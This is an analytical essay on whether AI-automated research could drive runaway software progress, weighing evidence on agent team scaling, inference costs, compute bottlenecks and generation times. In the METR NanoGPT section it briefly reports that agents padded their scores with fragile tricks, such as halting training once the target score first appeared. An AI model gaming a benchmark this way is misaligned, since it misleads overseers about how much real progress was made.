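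In AI research, improvements that work separately often don't work together. Two changes to a training method, for example, may cancel each other out. A change may also help a small model but not a large one, and testing it on the large one takes chips and time. Random variation can make a useless change look successful, as it did in Owen and Bye's test. A thousand agents trying changes would produce many more of these false successes, and someone would have to pay for the experiments that exposed them.

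Some AI research does resemble mathematics in this respect. For example, an agent trying to speed up a program can quickly measure how fast the program runs and check that it still gives the right answers. Most experiments on team size use tasks of this kind, so they probably overstate how easily agents could divide the rest of AI research.

### What the results imply for λ

A few of the experiments allow a rough estimate of λ for a single task. If a team with N times as many agents reaches the same result S times as fast, then S = N^λ, so λ = log S / log N. For the 15 agents that worked 6.6 times as fast as one agent, this gives λ ≈ 0.7.

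| Experiment | Task | Change in team size | Speed-up | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Machine-learning competitions | 1 to 8 | about 8 | about 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Making a program faster | 1 to 15 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Zarov and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | 1 to 9 | about 3 | 0.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding pandoc | 8 to 128 | about 3 | 0.4 |

These are rough calculations from results that researchers collected for other purposes. The table also leaves out the failures. No value of λ between 0 and 1 can describe the flag test, where adding agents eventually made the result worse. A single number also can't describe the machine-learning competitions, where eight agents made excellent use of their first three hours but had almost no advantage over four after a day.

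The estimates make it unlikely that λ is close to zero for work with a clear score, but they don't settle whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out. In the standard model, it speeds up if λη/β is above 1, where η measures how much research labour grows as software improves and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With η at 1.5 and β at 1, as in the earlier example, the loop barely speeds up if λ is 0.7 (λη/β = 1.05) and dies out if λ is 0.4 (λη/β = 0.6).

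The experiments measure how quickly a team reaches a particular score on one problem, and most of those problems need little experiment compute. The λ in the growth equation describes how fast an entire laboratory improves its software when it adds researchers. None of the experiments measures this for frontier research, the work of developing the most capable models. λ may also change as developers learn to organise agents better, which is the improvement that Trammell's theory depends on. The difference between the independent and well-organised teams in these tests suggests there is still plenty of room for this improvement.

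A laboratory's λ could be higher than these estimates, because it could spread a million agents over thousands of projects and avoid much of the duplication that occurs when they all work on one problem. It could also be lower, because many of those projects would have no clear score, and their results would be harder to check and combine. To find out, a laboratory would have to vary the number of agents across a large part of its real research, keep the number of chips for their experiments constant, and wait to see how much its next models improved.

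## Is it too expensive to run AI researchers?

Copies of an AI model need no salary, but each one takes up chips that could serve customers or test ideas. If the cost of each new improvement rose faster than its value, companies would stop adding AI researchers. Recursive self-improvement could then stall even though AI could do the research.

Whether running AI researchers is affordable depends on what an agent costs per task, how much more it achieves with a bigger budget, and how many agents a fixed stock of chips can run. An agent may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might do a week's work for a few dollars but achieve almost nothing more with another thousand.

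### What OpenAI's researchers spend

By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and someone at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these figures at API prices, the rates it charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 a year for the median member and $1.75 million for the heavier user. The investor Tunguz puts the heavier user at $2.5 million because he counts every day of the year. A junior AI researcher might start on about $300,000, so the median member's inference costs about half that salary and the heavier user's almost six times as much as the salary.

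OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own use. Those prices also have to help cover expenses such as training, so they are a poor guide to what it costs to run a model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that API prices differ more than tenfold between providers. The true costs are hard for outsiders to estimate. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated the inference costs of GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* and raised their figure within six weeks after receiving new information.

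The internal cost isn't necessarily lower, though. A chip that runs an agent for an OpenAI researcher can't serve a customer at the same time. If customers want more than the company can supply, running the agent costs OpenAI the revenue from a lost sale, which may be close to the API price.

### What one task costs

The clearest comparison with people comes from TasteVal, the test in which models and human experts designed experiments for the same coding agent to run. An average attempt cost $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, including chips, and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in pay at $119 an hour. The model was about 32 times cheaper, and its results were slightly better than the best expert's. Its cost could probably fall further. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the model that designs the experiments about fivefold, with no loss of performance, through a small change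 that let the software reuse text it had already processed.

A slightly better result can cost much more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on a set of AI research tasks in June and July 2026. Opus 4.7 scored highest, 0.790, at an average inference cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and two cheaper models did somewhat worse for about $4. Paying five times as much for a 2% higher score would be wasteful for routine programming, but it might be worthwhile for a decision that commits thousands of chips.

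Inference prices have fallen quickly for any given level of ability. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. But it warns that a reliable research result also needs data preparation, checking and correction, which can take weeks or months. AI laboratories want the best available model for their research, and its cost may follow a different trend.

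### Are the best agents getting more expensive?

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can complete, but not what the agent costs to run. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs were growing faster than task length. He took a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon lengthens as its spending limit rises, and divided spending by time horizon to get an hourly cost. The hours are hours of human work, so an agent that spent $10 on a task that takes a person two hours would cost $5 an hour.

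At the task length where its hourly cost was lowest, every model was cheaper than a human engineer (about $120 an hour). These lowest costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. But costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord saw as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, companies could afford to use agents for a given task only some time after METR had shown that agents could do it.

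A reply published in 2026 used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the inference cost of a successful attempt with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks near the limit of each model's ability, leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and that share hadn't risen as time horizons grew. The reply then recalculated the horizons, counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. Even with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, roughly as fast as with no cap.

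The disagreement is mostly about which spending to count. A time horizon is a statistical estimate based on tasks of many lengths, and it depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method therefore divides a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Ord also had to use METR's estimates of the prices of OpenAI's newer models. METR based those estimates on an expensive older model, and Ord warned that the true costs might be several times lower.

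The reply also has a weakness, because it mainly counts successful attempts, and agents probably succeed more often at the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures made several of OpenAI's reasoning models look more expensive but didn't produce an upward trend. The reply is the better guide to what a company would pay, because a company can set a spending limit and abandon any attempt that exceeds it. Ord's figures are still a useful warning that getting the last bit of performance out of a model can be very expensive.

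Both calculations leave out the cost of checking the AI's work. If an attempt costs 3% of what a person would cost to do the task, and half of all attempts fail, each success costs 6%. If a person also spends a tenth of the time the task normally takes checking each attempt, checking adds another 20% per success, more than three times the cost of the AI.

### What happens when agents have to try again

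Failures matter much more on long tasks. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, and its chance of success halves with every five hours of task length. An 80-hour task is sixteen of these five-hour periods, so the chance of success is one in 2^16, and the agent needs 65,536 attempts on average. Under the same assumption of constant risk, a task of T hours takes an average of 2^(T/H) attempts, where H is the agent's time horizon, the task length in hours at which it succeeds half the time.

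If each attempt cost 3% of the human price, the agent would cost almost 2,000 times as much as a person overall. Even if the agent were a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost about 20 times as much as a person. On these assumptions, agents would be cheaper only for tasks of up to about 25 hours.

A longer time horizon helps far more than a lower price, because it reduces the exponent:

| Time horizon | Average attempts at an 80-hour task | Cost compared with a person |
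|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 65,536 | about 2,000 times |
| 10 hours | 256 | about 8 times |
| 20 hours | 16 | about half |
| 40 hours | 4 | about an eighth |

Going from five hours to 40 would take three doublings, or about 13 months at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days.

The calculation also assumes that an agent has to start over whenever it fails. Suppose instead that someone divides the 80-hour task into sixteen five-hour stages and checks each one before the next begins. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes 32 attempts, or twice the work of getting every stage right the first time. If each check takes half an hour, a person spends 16 hours on checks instead of 80 hours on the task.

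Failed attempts often also produce something useful, such as working code or evidence that an idea doesn't work. When the single agent in Zhang and colleagues' test spent 98 hours making a program faster, one bad change didn't undo its earlier gains. But checkpoints help only if somebody can tell whether a stage has gone well, which is hard in open-ended research.

Retrying can also fail in a way that the calculation doesn't account for. A 50% success rate might mean that an agent has an even chance at every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. In the second case, retrying doesn't help, because the agent solves a task on the first attempt or not at all. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, thinks the evidence broadly favours this second possibility, and that there are few tasks that agents can do only at a higher cost than humans.

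If he's right, OpenAI's bills could understate the value of its agents. A company would get a lot of valuable work for a small sum and then stop spending, because more money would buy little.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Problems with a continuous score show more precisely how much extra spending improves the result. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and people by an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would make the same improvement. Below that budget the agent does better, and above it the person does. A later METR note formally defines the expenditure horizon as the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's.

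METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their improvements, totaling 9.8%, took them about 140 hours. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind the other entries to get about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

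METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. When METR retested the results, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. These gains are small compared with what people have achieved in the contest, using labour that METR estimates was worth about $250,000.

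Some of the gains also had little practical value. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest came from fragile tricks, such as stopping the training the first time the model reached the target score. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load data.

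Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this was partly because it gave every agent constant access to 32 chips. A cheaper set-up would have cut costs, but METR doubts that it would have helped the agents find bigger improvements. The estimate for humans leaves out chips because the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their entries. People seem to have needed far fewer experiments for each useful idea.

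The results depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR suspects that its estimate is too low, since it leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking and the academic research they drew on. A higher estimate would make the agents look better.

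METR lists other limits. It tested agents working alone, although a person with an agent's help might do better than either would alone. The measure works poorly where progress comes in rare leaps. An agent also looks worse if earlier agents have already found the easy improvements, and AI had produced at least one of the records that led up to METR's starting point. METR couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on NanoGPT, which would distort the results in ways that are hard to predict.

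### Why agents can be cheap at first and then hit a wall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If a company spends x on people and y on agents, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

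h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

Here p and q are the rates at which people and agents, respectively, find improvements per dollar. Spending on agents, y, appears only in the first half of the formula, so no amount of it will produce the improvements that agents can't find.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast as people for the same money. With p at 0.1 and q at 1 per thousand dollars, the shares found are:

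| Budget | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is just over $5,000. But the company should switch to people after spending about $1,800 on agents, because from then on each extra dollar achieves more when spent on human work.

Under this model, a company can't double its gains by running a good agent twice, because the first run finds most of the improvements that agent can find. A more capable agent can find more, so each new AI model should bring a burst of improvements that soon runs out. Consistent with this, McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that newer AI models did better mainly because they could do more tasks, and do them more reliably, and less because they used computing power more efficiently.

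Self-improvement could stall even if AI researchers cost almost nothing, because an agent can find only so many improvements at its level of ability. Lower prices would bring it to that limit sooner, but only greater ability would raise the limit. The loop would sustain itself without people only if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty describe their model of the loop as a proof of concept. It leaves out the cost of experiments and the possibility that a human discovery could create new improvements that agents can find.

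### What newer models get for the money

METR's test didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, compares 18 models, including these three, on another version of the NanoGPT contest. The aim is to reach the same standard in the fewest training steps. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39%, while Opus 5 closed 54% and Fable 5 closed 82%.

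Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap in its first day and took almost eight more days to close another 41%. Its progress slowed a great deal but didn't stop. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, the chips for that run would have cost about $4,200. Prime Intellect doesn't estimate what the human record cost, so we can't calculate an expenditure horizon. These were also each model's best runs, and none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

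Using more chips can make up for a shortage of good ideas, but it costs more. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described two older agents that beat the human record of the time, 2,990 steps. The better one needed 2,930. Together they used about 14,000 chip-hours on roughly 10,000 training runs. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 2% improvement would cost $35,000. Prime Intellect spent much less because it used chips that would otherwise have been idle, but a laboratory whose chips were always busy would have had to give up other work.

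In TasteVal, humans no longer seem to have an advantage on larger budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn compared performance against spending on four tasks. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout the range they tested, so it had no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this became true across frontier AI research, many definitions would count AI research as automated. Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that experts would pull ahead with more chip time, but TasteVal's problems are short and clearly scored, so the results can't establish whether experts would do so on open-ended work.

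Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the gain from making a model think more is worth the money. They required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while each experiment ran, rather than sit idle, until it had produced a large amount of text or the experiment had finished. This made it about 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, though the margin of error includes no gain at all, and raised the total cost by 53%. At the recent rate of progress, newer models would bring the same gain in about six weeks. Most companies would do better to wait for those models, but a leading laboratory can't, because its own researchers have to build them.

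### How many AI researchers can run on a stock of chips?

TasteVal's costs allow a rough estimate. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. Its experiments could use 40 chip-hours, worth $100 at $2.50 an hour, which leaves about $182 for inference. That would rent an H100 for 73 hours. The median expert spent 67 hours on an attempt, so if API prices matched the cost of the chips, it would take about 1.1 chip-hours of inference to replace one hour of an expert's work. A chip can run for 8,760 hours a year, and a person works about 2,000:

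8,760 ÷ 1.1 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 4

One H100 would therefore do the work of about four experts, and 100,000 H100s would do the work of about 400,000. If the same chips also had to run experiments as small as those in TasteVal, they would do the work of about 260,000 experts. Chan and colleagues estimated that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By this calculation, each million researcher equivalents would need about 250,000 H100s for inference alone.

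The true number could be higher, because API prices probably exceed the cost of running the model. The $182 also includes the cost of the agent that wrote the code, which the human experts didn't write either. But these AI researchers match experts only on problems like TasteVal's, and a lab's experiments would often need far more than one chip.

More efficient software would raise the number, which is why Tadepalli's efficiency condition matters so much. But if running costs halved, a laboratory might not run twice as many copies of the same AI. It could instead run the same number of copies of a better AI that cost twice as much. The apple-picking model suggests that this would often be the wiser choice, since more copies of the old AI would soon run out of improvements they could find.

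### Do falling prices keep up with rising use?

So far, cheaper inference hasn't made research bills smaller. The median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz, and $600 by mid-August, a more than fortyfold increase. Spending could have risen about this much even if each task became cheaper, for example if the cost per task halved while researchers gave their agents 80 times as many tasks.

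Another fortyfold rise would bring the cost for the median researcher to $24,000 a day, or $6 million a year. OpenAI might think the results were worth it, but it would have to buy more chips or divert them from customers and experiments. A shortage of chips therefore looks more likely than a high price per task to limit the number of AI researchers, at least for work that agents can already do.

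Making AI researchers cheaper also helps less when experiments take up most of the budget. In a METR run where experiments made up 80% of the cost, free inference would have cut the total by only a fifth, enough for a laboratory to do 1.25 times as much research for the same money.

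## Would experiments and training runs hold progress back?

Even if AI researchers cost nothing to run, they would still need chips to test their ideas. A new training method can seem sound in theory and still make a model worse, and often the only way to find out is to train a model with it. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of these tests, no matter how many researchers it has or how capable they are.

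Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The note's imaginary sceptic accepts that better researchers would waste less chip time, but argues that once each experiment used as little compute as possible, the number of experiments they could run would limit them. Because ideas get harder to find, each further improvement would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

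### How fixed experiments create a ceiling

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, with K for experiment compute and L for research labour, it reads:

speed of progress = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are multiples of today's amounts, so today's speed is 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly progress currently depends on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, the speed therefore cannot exceed a^(1/ρ). If a is 1/2, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

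At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 2^1, so unlimited labour would only double today's pace. At a σ of about 0.83, it is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. At σ = 1 or above, there is no ceiling. The table shows the speed of research with equal weights, compared with today:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ ≈ 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
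| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If experiments had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at σ ≈ 0.83 would fall from 32 to 7.6.

A ceiling of 32 would still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose a laboratory whose software was improving threefold a year gained unlimited AI labour overnight, with no duplication penalty, and that each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate (β = 1). Progress would start 32 times as fast as before, then slow to its old rate once software was 32 times as efficient. Reaching that point would take between ten and eleven months, compared with just over three years at the old pace. With a ceiling of two, the burst would end in less than six months, after a single doubling.

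Economists' estimates of σ come from other parts of the economy, and Davidson reports that they imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. But an AI laboratory may not resemble a factory in this respect.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected yearly figures on staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The figures cover 2014 to 2024, but two of the companies are recent, so there are only 27 observations.

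The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When staff become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute per employee. At σ = 2, for example, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu first measured experiment compute as raw computing power and got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

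The answers differ because the two measures imply opposite trends in price. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on it. When people spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model uses a thousand times as much, an experiment at a tenth of that model's size costs a hundred times more than before. By this second measure, the laboratories were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't manage without it.

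The second estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio may also be wrong. According to the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, although the two sources may define experiments differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't change σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

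The answer depends heavily on which measure is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, a software explosion can happen on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research, r, as in the standard model.

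Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on compute mixed. The important unknown is whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and better methods might extend those predictions further.

### Could AI researchers manage with smaller experiments?

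Davidson thinks the limit is weaker than the estimates from other industries suggest. Much of the argument is that a laboratory could use abundant thinking to design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, learn more from small models and improve all the software the experiments use. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to use extra thinking. On TasteVal's small problems, Claude Opus 5.5 already needs less than half as much experiment time as the best human experts.

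The estimates from factories also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every employee were as good as a company's best rather than its median. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the survey question is closer to an intelligence explosion, in which the AIs doing the research would get smarter as well as more numerous.

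Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs then grow during the explosion, and the limit on progress disappears. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability while their best models improve. If they always need to test ideas at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms don't help, because the same chips allow no more runs of that size than before.

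Davidson replies that such a requirement should already have slowed progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet software has kept improving. This is a good argument against the most rigid version of the limit, but it is less persuasive against a milder one, because research staff grew over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments.

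*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how large experiments need to be. It examined 36 improvements to pretraining, the main phase of a model's training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, and about half with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, for example because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

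The compute used in experiments behind the other improvements has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that is roughly a hundredfold for experiments and at least a thousandfold for training. Experiments have therefore been getting larger, but more slowly than training runs, so the truth may lie between Whitfill and Wu's two measures.

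Barnett's figures cover only the original research. They leave out failed attempts, unpublished work at the leading companies and most of the later large-scale tests, which could use the most compute. Even by Barnett's count, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about a thousand H100s to develop if the trend continued.

A critic in the discussion of Davidson's note used history to argue against a low σ. The critic pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If σ were well below 1, growth this uneven should have made labour the bottleneck and extra compute nearly worthless. Laboratories should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but they still want all the chips they can get.

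At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, progress would be about 5.5 times slower if researchers did a tenth as much work, but only 1.8 times faster if they did ten times as much. A low σ therefore implies that extra thinking stops helping much at almost exactly the level of today's staff. That would be an odd coincidence, but it is less odd given that companies choose how much of each input to buy and would try to avoid having far too much of either.

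Davidson accepted the historical argument against a low σ when the scarce input is raw compute. But the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has changed far less than raw compute, so the historical record doesn't show what happens when labour grows thousands of times faster than the number of experiments.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would do little to hold progress back until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems somewhat optimistic. By the formula, with a workforce only a thousand times larger, research would already go just a third as fast if σ were 0.83 as it would if σ were 1. Davidson also rules out lower values largely on the judgement that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, and one below thirty times somewhat implausible.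 Conversations with AI researchers support that judgement, but the maximum speed is the point in dispute.

### What if better methods pay off only at scale?

A laboratory with fixed chips has a second problem. Some methods mainly help large models, so their benefits stop growing when training runs do.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the best-known improvements from that period. Together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested,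 they could explain less than a hundredfold gain for models that small.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, at several sizes. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest standard and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one, which takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that an early version of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient at that scale.

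The other change that helped more at larger scales was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, or nearly twelve doublings. The two scale-dependent changes account for about ten of them.

A company could therefore adopt the Transformer, invent nothing else, and still appear to make rapid software progress as it bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large modern models would seem to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but would show no gain when compared with ordinary Transformers.

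Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and let capability be T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, improving A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. After that, even if the laboratory's AI researchers keep finding better algorithms, capability doesn't rise until the laboratory gets more compute.

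Good ideas can also be hard to recognise in small tests, because a method that would greatly improve a large model may look mediocre in a small one. The reverse happens too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers with better judgement might need fewer large tests, but they would have to predict effects that nobody had yet seen.

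The evidence for this limit also has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their 2023 figures extrapolate the trend to runs roughly 100,000 times larger than any they did. They didn't test better training data or the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. The 2024 study looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible. The controlled comparisons are stronger evidence than that statistical analysis because they change one thing at a time, but they are much better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is at the frontier.

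Past progress may also have depended on scale because developers expected to get more chips. A company that plans to train a model ten times larger next year has more reason to look for methods that suit large models than for methods that get more out of small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with fixed compute might instead learn to make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

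Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. That argument is reasonable for methods that would have been useful anyway, but weaker for those that help mainly when chips are scarce. Ho sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson puts the chance of a similar gain on fixed hardware at 10% to 40%, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments might suggest.

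### How to measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software. If groups with little compute did almost as well as the others, the need for experiments would only weakly limit progress. They also want researchers to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones, which would show how far the small runs can be trusted. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do them.

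Cunningham and colleagues would like a laboratory to vary labour and compute at random, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. The laboratory could run the experiment more cheaply with AI agents instead of human teams. An even cheaper option would be to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey probably wouldn't settle much. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 41% at σ = 1, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. With a hundred times as much labour, research would speed up twofold at σ = 0.5 and tenfold at σ = 1. A laboratory could never hire that many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a small project while keeping the project's experiment budget fixed.

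Laboratories are already changing how they divide compute between experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments were the only thing holding OpenAI back, moving chips from experiments to agents would have slowed its research. The company evidently thought the extra labour was worth it. But the share must have started below 1%, so its growth is little evidence of what would happen if agents used half the chips.

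### How short can each round become?

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for its results. Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can take three months or more, and the new model needs testing before it can take over the research. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and argues that the usual equations are wrong because they leave it out.

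In the standard model, software improves continuously, and every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. If r stays above 1, growth approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which software would pass every finite level of efficiency. In reality, improvements arrive in rounds, and each round adds a finite amount. Software could therefore reach an asymptote only if infinitely many rounds finished before that date, which would require the rounds to get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite.

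If the first round takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's sum, all the rounds together take 200 days. But if the second round takes a half of 100 days, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero. The first ten take 293 days and the first thousand about 749. Ord shows that no improvement per round, however large, can produce an asymptote in this second case, whereas in the first case adding the same small amount each round is enough.

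If generation times have a minimum, as Ord expects, the pace of progress depends on how much each generation improves software efficiency. Suppose the minimum is a month. If each generation adds the same amount of efficiency, growth becomes close to linear. If each doubles efficiency, growth is exponential, at up to 4,096-fold a year. If the multiple itself rises, from two to four to eight, growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time.

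The steady exponential growth that Ord finds plausible would count as a stall, but it could still be far faster than anything people have seen. Progress might accelerate for a long time first, depending on how far generation times can fall before they reach their minimum.

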